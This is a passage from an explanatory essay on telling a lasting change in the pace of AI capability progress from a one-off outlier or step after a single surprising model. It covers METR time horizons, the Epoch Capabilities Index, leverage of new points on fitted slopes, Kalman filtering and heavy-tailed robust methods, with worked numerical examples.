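# Telling trend continuation from regime change after one surprising AI model

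## Capability trends and the inference from one surprising model

AI developers release new general-purpose models every few weeks, and a few research groups test them and put the results on common scales. When researchers plot these scores against release dates, the best models of the past several years fall close to a straight line. Forecasters extend the line to guess when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, so their forecasts depend heavily on its slope. Occasionally a new model scores far above or below the line, and people argue over whether the pace of progress has changed. This question is partly statistical, because a model can score far from the line for several reasons, and only some of them involve a change in pace.

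Most of the debate runs on two scales: METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, grades AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR timed skilled professionals on these tasks. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes about 3 seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a financial testing tool with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. METR uses the geometric mean when several people finish a task, and a researcher estimates the time if nobody does.

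The AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the working time a skilled human needs for the task, and *h* and *β* are numbers that METR estimates for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the success rate is 50%, so *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with 50% probability. *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. An invented model with a time horizon of one hour and a *β* of 1 (using natural logarithms) would pass 50% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, 20% at four-hour tasks and 80% at 15-minute tasks, so its 80% time horizon would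 be 15 minutes.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work unattended. AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of passing every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% is a success rate across a mixture of tasks, so a different mixture would have given a different horizon.

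### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions scored from 0% to 100%. Models too weak for a benchmark all score near 0% and models too strong for it all score near 100%, so it often distinguishes between new models for only a year or two. The research group Epoch AI addresses this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

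The joining relies on item response theory, a branch of statistics that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model *m* gets a capability *C*, each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* works through two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which share a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a model's ECI from 140 to 150 lifts its expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. In practice, Epoch AI starts with the scores and estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all of them at once. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, provided enough other models link the tests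 together.

Epoch AI sets the scale by convention so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 15% better than one scoring 130.

### Slopes, doubling times and residuals

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic axis and fits a straight line to them, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on that axis. The slope is the number of doublings per year, and its inverse is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. That is about 1.7 doublings, or a 3.3-fold increase, per year. METR's estimates have changed since then.

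The ECI needs no such conversion, because the logistic formula already treats a fixed number of points as a fixed change in the odds of a right answer. Its slope is in points per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that capability on its original scale closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon (an R² of 0.85), with each 0.19 units of capability corresponding to one doubling. If progress is steady, the trends should therefore look straight on both plots, and they roughly do. Neither calculation uses release dates, so the straightness is a finding about AI models rather than a product of the method.

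Equal distances on a capability axis may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that equal steps on the ECI are equal only because Epoch AI assumes the same logistic curve for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data fix the order of the models but not the distances between them. The essay also treats the two famous plots as the same picture with a transformed axis. If so, their agreement about a speed-up is weaker corroboration than it looks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's later suite of 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI models between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though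 both are tenfold increases and look identical on the plot.

This seriously weakens any claim about how *big* a leap was. It matters less for a comparison between neighbours on the scale, which only requires that a step mean about the same thing for the new model as for the models just before it. Unfortunately, a record-breaking model is by definition at the end of the scale, where that assumption is hardest to check because long tasks are scarce.

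A residual is the distance of a model's score above or below the trend line. Suppose the line through earlier models predicts a time horizon of 4 hours for a given date, and a model released that day has one of 8 hours. Its residual is one doubling. If the doubling time is seven months, the model is seven months ahead of trend. On the ECI, a residual of 5 points against a slope of 15 points a year is equivalent to four months. "Months ahead" is a convenient unit but easy to misread, because it measures the model's position relative to the trend and doesn't indicate how fast its successors will improve.

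### Measurement error and real scatter

Scatter is the usual size of the residuals, and it has two sources. In symbols, the score of model *i* released at time *t* is

$$y_i = a + b\,t_i + u_i + e_i,$$

where *a* + *bt* is the trend line, *u* is the amount by which the model really is better or worse than the trend, and *e* is the error in measuring it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, includes a term like *u* on the grounds that nobody seriously expects all models released on one date to be equally capable. Developers differ in budget, methods and aims. Ho and colleagues found Claude models doing better than their general capability predicted on a coding benchmark, and worse on one built around images.

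METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the usual error bars on a time horizon at a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for models near the top of the task suite. Most of that error comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which also measures some smaller sources. For example, replacing the logistic curve with reasonable alternatives lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%. The human times are also imprecise, with 80% of individual timings falling within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

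Much of this error is common to all models, however. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high, which shifts the whole line upward but barely changes the residuals. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon, and it also means that a model's published error bar overstates the uncertainty in its distance from the line. The errors cancel less well for the strongest models, because only their horizons depend heavily on the longest tasks, few of which have been timed with humans. METR suspects that the lengths of most of these tasks are overestimated, as extreme values in noisy data usually are, and that correcting for this might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from no cut to 60% is possible. Such an error would inflate the horizons of the same models that people find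 surprising.

The two kinds of scatter can be hard to distinguish in practice. When METR removed the publicly available tasks from its suite, one leading model's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks where it had done very well. METR takes this as an example of how much a small number of tasks can matter. But the model also seems to be unusually good at that kind of work, which would make part of the excess real. The distinction still matters because more tasks and better human timings reduce measurement error but can't remove a real difference between models. Whether such a difference lasts depends on future models.

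### The argument from one surprising model

The inference from a surprising model to a new rate of progress has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The model lies further from the trend line than scatter explains.
2. The gap does not come from the choice of window, models or dates.
3. No one-off input explains the gap.
4. The gap is the start of a lasting change in slope, and not an outlier or a step.
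5. **So** the estimated rate of progress should change.

People seldom state the inference this explicitly. *Over eight months of progress in two* is a LessWrong essay on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and scored on the AECI, its own variant of the ECI. The essay asks whether the model's jump began a faster trend and discusses what would follow if it did, but concludes that the jump is more likely an outlier.

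The scatter of earlier models around the trend line comes first, because a new model that falls within it leaves nothing to explain. A residual of one doubling is surprising if earlier models stayed within a fifth of a doubling of the line, but not if they regularly missed it by a full doubling.

The next premise depends on choices the analyst makes. One is the window, the range of release dates whose models are included in the fit. A model may score well above a line fitted to six years of releases but fall on a line fitted to the last two. In that case, any change of pace came earlier, and the new model is poor evidence of another change. Fitting only the frontier, meaning the best score reached by any model up to a given date, also produces a different line from fitting every release. Dates matter because a developer can hold back a finished model for months, and plotting it at a different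 date changes its residual without changing its score.

A one-off input, such as a single jump in the computing power spent on training, improves a model without speeding up later progress. Kwa and colleagues considered whether this had happened in their own data. Horizons had perhaps grown faster since 2024 because developers had begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions. That training might have given a single boost, with growth slowing once developers had used up the easy gains, but Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely to raise the growth rate.

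The argument depends mostly on its last premise. An outlier is a residual for one model that does not carry over to later ones. A step permanently moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Only a slope change, which is what "regime change" usually means in this debate, alters the rate of progress. The slope is easy to misjudge even with data on many models. When Ho and colleagues ran a detector for accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

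A change in slope can shift a forecast much more than a step does. Kwa and colleagues estimated that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, then about eight doublings away, in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon, which is a step, would delay that date by 0.6 years. Doubling the doubling time, which is a slope change, would delay it by 4.8 years.

All four premises have to be true, but none of them has to be certain. Someone who gives each premise an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about 41%. That may still justify moving the estimated rate part of the way, but how far is a separate question.

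The same premises apply to a disappointing model, with the signs reversed. It must fall further below the trend line than scatter explains, the cause must be neither the analyst's choices nor a one-off such as an unusually small training run, and its successors must fall further behind the trend. But a low score has an extra possible explanation, because models do worse when testers give them poor tools or instructions. Kwa and colleagues regard their measurements as a reasonable lower bound for this reason. Also, if an analyst plots and fits only record-breaking models, a weak model will never appear below the line, and a slowdown will appear as a period with no new points.

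## Outlier, lasting step or faster slope

People who argue about a surprising model usually agree on its score. They disagree about how later models will score. Adding one term to the equation for the trend line makes each position exact:

$$y_i = a + b\,t_i + g_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *ε* is the whole scatter, *u* + *e* in the earlier equation, and *g* is any further departure from the line. If the surprising model is number *k*, with release date *t<sub>k</sub>* and a jump of size *J*, the rival readings are:

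- Ordinary scatter: *g* is 0 for every model, and model *k* happens to have a large *ε*.
- Outlier: $g_k = J$, and *g* is 0 for every other model.
- Step: $g_i = J$ for model *k* and all later models.
- Temporary step: $g_i = J\,\delta^{\,t_i-t_k}$ for model *k* and all later models, with *δ* between 0 and 1, so the excess fades and scores return to the old line.
- Slope change: $g_i = c\,(t_i - s)$ for every model after the break date *s*, so the slope goes from *b* to *b* + *c*.

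Ordinary scatter and an outlier lead to the same forecast, because later models return to the trend line in both cases. But an outlier has a specific cause, such as training data that happened to include a benchmark's questions.

A temporary step is progress brought forward. For example, a developer might spend next year's computing budget early, and its next few models would then gain less than usual. The formula comes from the statistics of economic series. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, point out that it gives an outlier when *δ* is 0 and a lasting step when *δ* is 1. They suggest 0.7 as a working value, so 70% of the excess remains from one observation to the next.

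A step and a slope change can also happen together. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* analyses 190 published series with an equation that has a separate term for each. Estimating a change in slope takes at least two measurements after the break, as *The performance of interrupted time series designs* notes, so one new point is not enough to estimate both terms.

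### What a single score leaves open

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, credits Fox with the first classification of these surprises, in 1972. Fox separated additive outliers, which alter one observation, from innovation outliers, which are shocks to the underlying process. How an innovation outlier affects later scores depends on that process. If scores are independent draws around a fixed line, the shock doesn't affect later scores and is an ordinary outlier. If each model builds on the last and gains accumulate, the same shock becomes a step. The straight-line equation assumes independent draws, so an analyst who uses it has to allow for steps explicitly.

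Tsay later produced a single method for detecting both kinds of outlier along with permanent and temporary changes of level, but it did not reliably distinguish them. *Detection of outliers and level shifts in time series* (2000) cites Balke's finding that when the level changes, the method can misidentify what happened.

Telling these cases apart is harder at the end of a series, where a newly released model always is, and no method can fix that. Chen and Liu estimate the size of each type of disturbance from the surprising observation and everything after it. When nothing comes after it, the estimate for every type equals that observation's residual, so they conclude that the type cannot be identified from the data.

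In 1971 Harrison and Stevens published a forecasting method that deals with this by tracking several explanations at once, and in 1976 they set out its foundations more generally. *Estimating and Forecasting Univariate and Multivariate Time Series Using Dynamic Linear Models* (Bolstad, 1990) explains the method with four possible states at each observation: no change, an outlier, a step and a slope change. The analyst gives each state a prior probability. When an observation arrives, the method updates the level and slope of the line for each of the 16 combinations of previous and present state, then adjusts each combination's probability according to how probable it made the observation. It then merges the 16 results into four, one for each present state, so that the calculation doesn't grow with every observation.

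Bolstad tried this on 50 artificial observations with a scatter of 1. Observation 6 contained an outlier of −6, and a step of +5 began at observation 36. The table gives the probability of each state at those two points, first when the surprise arrived and then after one more observation.

| State | Prior | Obs. 6 (truly an outlier), at once | Obs. 6, one later | Obs. 36 (truly a step), at once | Obs. 36, one later |
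|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Outlier | 8% | 88.9% | 99.8% | 86.9% | 15.5% |
| Step | 1% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 10.9% | 73.3% |
| Slope change | 1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The two "at once" columns are nearly the same, although one surprise was an outlier and the other a step. In both, an outlier is exactly eight times as probable as a step, which is the ratio Bolstad started with. The surprising observation was evidence that something had happened, but it did not change the odds between outlier and step, because Bolstad assumed that both come in the same range of sizes. One more observation made the step almost five times as probable as the outlier.

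The probability of a slope change fell sharply in both cases. In Bolstad's set-up, a slope change first affects the observation after it, so it explains a sudden jump no better than no change does.

As a result, the estimated line hardly moves after one surprise, though its uncertainty grows. If the next observation is surprising in the same direction, the line shifts quickly. Bolstad also cites a 1983 comparison by Fildes, which found that the method's average accuracy was unremarkable but that it avoided large errors.

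The choice of prior odds is the weak point. Bolstad simply chose 8 to 1, and nobody has a long enough record of AI surprises to calculate an equivalent figure. Outside knowledge can help, and Bolstad recommends changing the prior probabilities when the forecaster knows of a shock, such as a drought or a new excise duty when forecasting demand for alcoholic drinks. With an AI model, a new training method that other developers can copy should raise the odds of a lasting step, and a high score that depends on one or two benchmarks should raise the odds of an outlier. People can weigh such evidence very differently, which is partly why they still dispute whether Claude Mythos Preview was a lasting step.

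### A worked example

Suppose a trend rises by 15 points a year with a scatter of 2.5 points, and a model exactly on the line scores 140. Two months later the line has reached 142.5, but a new model scores 147.5, 5 points above the line. The table gives the expected excess over the old line under each reading, with months counted from the model that scored 140. The row for the temporary step assumes that the excess halves every four months.

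| Reading | Month 2 (the surprising model) | Month 6 (four months later) | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scatter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outlier of 5 points | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary step of 5 points | +5 | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| Step of 5 points | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Slope doubled since the previous model | +2.5 | +7.5 | +15 |

Ordinary scatter is a more plausible explanation than it looks. The 5-point excess is twice the scatter, and if residuals follow a normal distribution, about one model in 44 lands that far above the line by luck. But people pick out a model for discussion because it is far from the line, and among 20 models, the chance that at least one is that far above it is about 37%. For the same reason, the U.S. Census Bureau warns in the manual for its seasonal-adjustment software, X-13ARIMA-SEATS, that a program that searches a whole series for its most extreme points needs a stricter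 threshold than the usual two standard deviations.

The outlier and the step fit the new score equally well, so, as in Bolstad's example, the choice between them depends on the prior odds. They differ in what they predict for the next few months. If the surprising model was an outlier, typical models stay on the old line and only match its score of 147.5 in month 6. Four months without a new record would then be expected, and would not mean that progress had slowed.

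A doubled slope fits less well, because an extra 15 points a year adds only 2.5 points in two months, half the observed excess. The slope would have to triple to produce all 5 points in that time, and a 10-point excess would require a fivefold increase. A large, sudden jump therefore favours a step or an outlier over a modest slope change.

A 5-point jump, though, only slightly favors a step over a slope change. The doubled slope misses the observed score by 2.5 points, and misses of that size are common. A fair comparison should also account for the fact that nobody knew the size of the step or the slope change beforehand. Suppose that both can go in either direction, that steps have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that slope changes have a standard deviation of 15 points a year. A 5-point excess is then only about 1.2 times as probable under a step as under a slope change, which is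 practically no evidence. A 10-point excess is seven times as probable under a step. These ratios depend on the assumed sizes, and would be lower if very large slope changes were expected.

### What the next models add

A model at month 6 gives fairly good evidence on whether the surprise was an outlier or a step. The two predictions, 0 and +5, are two scatters apart. If an analyst draws the boundary halfway between them, scatter puts the model on the wrong side about 16% of the time. A step is harder to tell from a doubled slope, because +5 and +7.5 are only one scatter apart and the error rate rises to 31%. By month 12 this second gap has grown to 10 points and the error rate has fallen to about 2%. All these rates assume that the analyst knows the old line exactly, so real error rates would be higher.

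The date of the next model matters as much as its score. At month 4, a doubled slope has added 5 points, the same as the step. A model released then, two months after the surprising one, can be evidence against an outlier but can't distinguish a step from a faster slope. Several strong models in quick succession after a surprise do not prove acceleration, because a single step would explain them just as well.

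More models help if their scatter is independent. Averaging four models released around month 6 would halve the scatter to 1.25 points, and the predictions for the step and the doubled slope would then differ by twice the scatter. Four versions of one model would help much less, since they probably share strengths and weaknesses.

A temporary step is the hardest reading to rule out. At month 6 it predicts +2.5, halfway between the predictions for an outlier and a lasting step, and one model can't distinguish it from either. If developers had released a model four months early and then made no progress until the old trend line caught up, the excess would be zero by month 6, and only a model released in between could have distinguished the episode from an outlier. The Census Bureau's manual notes that the choice between a permanent and a temporary shift can matter for forecasts when the shift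 is near the end of the data. In this example, a forecaster who mistakes a temporary step for a lasting one will be about 4 points too high at month 12, which is more than three months of normal progress.

Official statisticians had to choose a default for this situation in March 2020, when the pandemic was about to produce extreme values at the end of nearly every economic series. Eurostat's *Guidance on Time Series Treatment in the Context of the COVID-19 Crisis* (2020) recommends treating such a value as an outlier at first, then comparing the outlier treatment with a temporary change and a level shift as new data arrive. It also allows statisticians to enter a level shift immediately if they expect the pandemic to affect the underlying trend.

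This seems a reasonable rule for AI trends too, but as Eurostat acknowledges, calling the last point an outlier assumes that the trend has not moved. An analyst who leaves the trend line unchanged until the next release is making that assumption, which can lead to worse forecasts. *Forecasting* cites work by Marczak and Proietti in which promptly detecting level shifts near the end of a series made predictions more accurate. An alternative is to publish two or three forecasts, one for each reading that is still plausible, dropping each one that later models rule out.

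### A disappointing model

Now suppose the model at month 2 is 5 points *below* the line. It scores 137.5, which is worse than the model released two months before it. A model at month 6 should score 147.5, back on the line, if the low score was an outlier, and 142.5 if it was the start of a lasting step down.

One sudden flop is weaker evidence of a slowdown than one sudden leap is of a speed-up. A halved slope would put the model at month 2 only 1.25 points below the line, and even a complete halt in progress would put it only 2.5 points below. Capability would have to be *falling* by 15 points a year to explain the full shortfall. A speed-up has no such limit, since a slope can in principle triple. The likelier explanations for a flop are bad luck, a problem with that model or a problem with the test.

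Slowdowns also take longer to recognise. A halved slope falls behind the old line by 0.625 points a month, so it takes 8 months to match a 5-point step down, while a doubled slope matches a 5-point step up in 4. At month 12 the halved slope is 7.5 points below the old line and the step is 5 points below, so they are still only one scatter (2.5 points) apart.

The two are even harder to tell apart on a plot that shows only record scores. After a step down, the lowered line doesn't return to 140 until month 4. Until then, the plot would probably show the same flat stretch whether progress had slipped by four months or stopped altogether.

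## How far one new point moves a fitted slope

Scores from later models may show whether a surprise was an outlier, a step or a change of slope, but analysts usually refit the trend line as soon as the new score comes out. The refit changes the estimated slope and every forecast that uses it.

The usual way to fit a trend line is ordinary least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of METR's time-horizon paper, uses it for the time-horizon trend and weights every model equally. A short calculation gives the effect of one extra model on such a fit.

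### The leverage formula

Take *n* earlier models with mean release date $\bar t$ and mean score $\bar y$, and let *S* be the sum of their squared distances from the mean date. The least-squares slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum (t_i-\bar t)(y_i-\bar y)}{S},$$

and the line passes through the point $(\bar t, \bar y)$. A new model arrives *d* years after the mean date and scores *r* points above the old line, so its score is $\bar y + bd + r$. Adding it to the data raises the bottom of the fraction from $S$ to $S + \frac{n}{n+1}d^2$, and the top from $bS$ to $bS + \frac{n}{n+1}d(bd+r)$. Dividing the new top by the new bottom and subtracting *b* gives the change in slope:

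$$\Delta b = r \times \frac{d/S}{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{d^2}{S}}$$

The residual *r* has to be measured from the line fitted *without* the new model. Refitting with the new model moves the line towards the new score, which makes the residual smaller.

The slope changes in proportion to the surprise, so a model 10 points above the line moves the slope twice as far as one 5 points above. The top of the fraction also depends on how far the new model's release date is from the mean date. A model released at the mean date has *d* = 0 and raises the whole line without tilting it, while one released long after that date tilts it strongly. *S* grows with the number of earlier models and the time they span, and a large *S* makes the slope hard to move.

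The denominator measures how large a prediction error to expect from the old fit. The 1 stands for the scatter of the new score, 1/*n* for uncertainty about the height of the old line, and *d*²/*S* for uncertainty about its slope, carried forward to the new date. Multiplying the sum of these three terms by the square of the scatter gives the variance of the prediction error.

A newly released model has more leverage than a typical earlier model because it is always at the end of the series. The oldest models also have high leverage because they are at the other end. When METR (2026) revised its task suite, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which helped to steepen the trend since 2023. An analyst looking only at the newest scores could easily miss this cause of the steeper slope.

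### Eight earlier models, or three

Suppose again that the slope is 15 points a year, the scatter is 2.5 points and a new model scores 5 points above the line. In one case the line is fitted to eight evenly spaced models released over two years, and in the other to three evenly spaced models released over six months. In both cases the new model comes out two months after the last model used in the fit.

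| | Eight models over two years | Three models over six months |
|---|---|---|
| *d*, from mean date to new model | 1.167 years | 0.417 years |
| *S* | 3.429 | 0.125 |
| *d*/*S* | 0.340 | 3.333 |
| 1 + 1/*n* + *d*²/*S* | 1.522 | 2.722 |
| Change in slope, points a year | +1.1 (7%) | +6.1 (41%) |
| Standard error of the old slope | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| Rise in the forecast one year after the new model | 2.8 points | 9.3 points |

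The same score raises the estimated pace of progress by 7% in one fit and by 41% in the other. With sixteen earlier models at the same spacing as the eight, the rise would be only 0.3 points a year, or about 2%.

The 41% change is large mostly because the slope fitted to three models was so uncertain. Its standard error was 7.1 points a year, so the true slope could easily have been 8 or 22. In both cases, the new model moves the estimate by a little over 0.8 of its previous standard error, so neither result would justify announcing a new rate of progress.

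A score this far above the forecast is also more likely to occur by chance when the series is short. Once the uncertainty of the fitted line is included, a model would land at least 5 points above the forecast about one time in 19 with eight earlier models, and one time in nine with three. The earlier figure of one in 44 assumed that the analyst knew the line exactly. Short windows react fastest to a real change of pace but also most strongly to luck, so the choice of window needs a justification other than its fit to the newest score.

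If the next models return to the old line, the surprising model also loses leverage, because its high score gradually moves towards the middle of the series and tilts the slope less. A later fit that starts at the surprising model will have an unusually high first point, which lowers the estimated slope instead of raising it.

### When the trend can drift

The leverage formula is a special case of a general rule for updating an estimate after each observation. *Adaptive Control* (Dumont, 2010), a set of lecture slides, gives the new estimate as the old estimate plus a gain times the prediction error. Here the prediction error is *r*, and the gain is the fraction that multiplies *r* in the leverage formula, which is 0.22 per year with eight earlier models and 1.22 per year with three.

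If the slope is assumed to be fixed, the gain shrinks towards zero as models accumulate, so after enough releases even a large surprise would barely move the estimate. That is sensible only if the slope really is fixed. *Recursive Estimation*, a set of notes from the University of Leicester, recommends giving recent data more weight when this is in doubt, and perhaps discarding observations past a certain age.

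The Kalman filter, named after Rudolf Kálmán, does this more gradually. It treats the quantity of interest as something that drifts between observations, and calculates how much weight each new observation deserves. In the simplest case there is one drifting quantity, and the gain is

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}.$$

*P* is the variance of the filter's forecast of the quantity just before the new observation, and *R* is the variance of the noise in that observation. Each observation reduces the uncertainty in the estimate, and drift adds some back before the next one. These effects eventually balance, and the gain settles at a level that depends only on the ratio of drift to noise. If the typical drift between observations is a tenth of the typical noise, each new observation moves the estimate about 10% of the way towards it. This rises to 28% when the drift is a third of the noise and 62% when they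 are equal.

A trend line needs a filter that tracks both its height and its slope. In the eight-model example, the estimated slope depends strongly on the assumed drift. To keep the arithmetic short, this calculation assumes that the slope was constant until the eighth model and may have changed since. If such changes are typically 2.5 points a year, the surprising model raises the estimated slope by 1.6 points a year instead of 1.1. The increase is 3.1 if changes are typically 5 points a year, and 12.6 if they are typically 15. A full Kalman filter would allow drift before every release, which would also give the older models less weight.

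Two people can agree on every score and still differ by a factor of 11 in how far they move the slope. Someone who thinks rates of progress rarely change should barely change the estimate after one model, while someone who thinks they often double or stall should almost double it. Eight models contain little information about how much the slope drifts, so each person's view has to rest largely on outside evidence, such as how often comparable trends have changed pace. The larger figures also assume that only scatter or a slope change can raise the score. Allowing for a lasting step up in scores would reduce them.

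### Extreme surprises and heavy tails

Ordinary least squares and the standard Kalman filter move their estimates four times as far for a surprise of 20 points as for one of 5. This is correct when both the noise and the changes in the trend are normally distributed. But it gives strange results for extreme scores. A normal distribution makes a residual of eight times the usual scatter practically impossible, so the fit can only accommodate such a score by moving the line a long way.

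A heavy-tailed distribution gives extreme values a small but realistic probability. The standard example is Student's *t* distribution, which resembles a normal distribution near the centre and has a parameter, called its degrees of freedom, that controls how thick its tails are. In *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, Gagnon (2025) started with 20 artificial observations along a line with a slope of 1, then kept raising the last observation and re-estimating the slope. The estimated slope kept rising with that observation when the model assumed normal noise, but not when it assumed Student's *t* noise.

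*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) traces this solution to de Finetti in 1961, with a first analysis by Lindley in 1968 and a formal theory from Dawid in 1973, Hill in 1974 and O'Hagan in 1979. The theory covers conflicts between an analyst's prior beliefs and a new observation. *Bayesian robustness modeling using regularly varying distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) credits Dawid and O'Hagan with finding conditions under which an analysis rejects either one in favour of the other. In broad terms, the analysis rejects the source of information with the heavier tails.

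For a trend in AI capabilities, the old line is the prior belief and the new model is the observation. Suppose the line may have stepped up or down since the last model, steps and noise both have a typical size of 2.5 points, and the old line is otherwise known exactly. The table shows the most probable step after surprises of different sizes. "Heavy-tailed" means Student's *t* with 4 degrees of freedom.

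| Surprise | Normal noise, normal steps | Heavy-tailed noise, normal steps | Normal noise, heavy-tailed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 points | 5.0 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 20 points | 10.0 | 1.6 | 18.4 |

The choice of tails makes no difference for a surprise of 5 points, but it almost entirely determines the answer for one of 20. If strange scores are more common than large steps in the trend, the analyst should dismiss most of the 20-point surprise and move the line *less* than for a surprise of 10 points. If scores are reliable but the trend occasionally jumps, the line should rise almost all the way to the new model's score.

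Both kinds of extreme event are plausible with AI models. If both have heavy tails in the example, the 20-point surprise has two equally probable answers, a step of about 1.3 points or one of about 18.7. Bolstad's example reached the same deadlock after a single surprise. Averaging the two answers would give a 10-point step, which describes neither possibility well.

Heavy-tailed noise similarly limits how far a large surprise moves the slope. In the eight-model example, suppose we summarise the eight earlier scores by the ordinary fit and assume Student's *t* noise for the new one. A 5-point surprise then raises the most probable slope by 1.0 points a year, about the same as under normal noise. A 20-point surprise raises it by only 0.5, compared with 4.5 under normal noise.

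This is of limited use for short series of AI models. Gagnon notes that an observation at an extreme position, such as the latest date, has to be further from the trend before the method discounts it. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020) adds that there must be enough ordinary observations to establish what is normal, and three earlier models probably aren't enough. Robust methods also use the data less efficiently when there are no outliers. O'Hagan and Pericchi conclude in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* that the formal results behind these methods do not extend to the complex models that statisticians routinely use.

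### Weighting by measurement error

The leverage formula treats every score as equally precise. If the new score is noisier than the earlier ones, the 1 in the formula becomes *k*, the variance of its noise divided by the variance of theirs:

$$\Delta b = r \times \frac{d/S}{k + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{d^2}{S}}$$

Doubling the noise makes *k* equal to 4. The 5-point surprise then raises the slope by 0.4 points a year in the eight-model case, about a third of its previous effect. With three earlier models, the rise is still 2.9 points a year, almost half of what it was, because much of the uncertainty came from the old line.

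Weighting each score by the inverse of its variance applies the same idea to every model in the fit. The variance should include real differences between models, so better testing can raise a model's weight only so far. For example, METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, then narrowed it to 170 to 729 minutes after more than doubling the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer. On a logarithmic scale, the interval shrank from 3.5 doublings to 2.1. If measurement error were the only source of scatter, the model's weight would have risen almost threefold. If real differences between models added scatter of half a doubling, the weight would only have doubled.

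These intervals are not quite right for the weights, because METR calculates each one separately and so includes the error that all models share. A better calculation would resample the task suite for all models together and measure how much each model's distance from the line varied.

Some error bars may also be too narrow. When Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one, some of their estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% intervals, which do not account for errors in the curve's shape. They also found that repeated attempts at a task add less information than independent attempts would. If a model's attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Testing a surprising model more times on the same tasks would therefore do little to justify giving it more weight.

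The choice of tasks can matter more. METR (2026) found that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, or 0.74 doublings, without the public tasks. If Opus 4.6 were the newest model in the eight-model example, the choice of suite would change the slope by about 0.16 doublings a year, or 6% of the rate METR had estimated for models since 2023. This one defensible choice about one model would move the slope about as much as the whole 5-point surprise.

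Kwa and colleagues found that weighted and ordinary least squares gave similar trends for their models, the best of which had a horizon of under two hours. Weighting is likely to matter more for recent models, because their scores are near the top of the task suite and are therefore much less precise than older models' scores. If error bars widen as scores rise, weighting also makes the fitted line too low at recent dates, because the stronger of two models released together gets less weight.

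METR has warned since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, therefore leaves models above 16 hours out of its trend fits, which gives them a weight of zero. This avoids unreliable measurements, but it excludes models because they scored highly. As more new models pass 16 hours, only the weaker ones remain in the fit, and the trend can appear to flatten when progress has continued or accelerated. Recording the excluded models as "above 16 hours" would keep the reliable part of the measurement, and statistical methods for censored data can fit a line to such scores.

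## Bayesian changepoint detection

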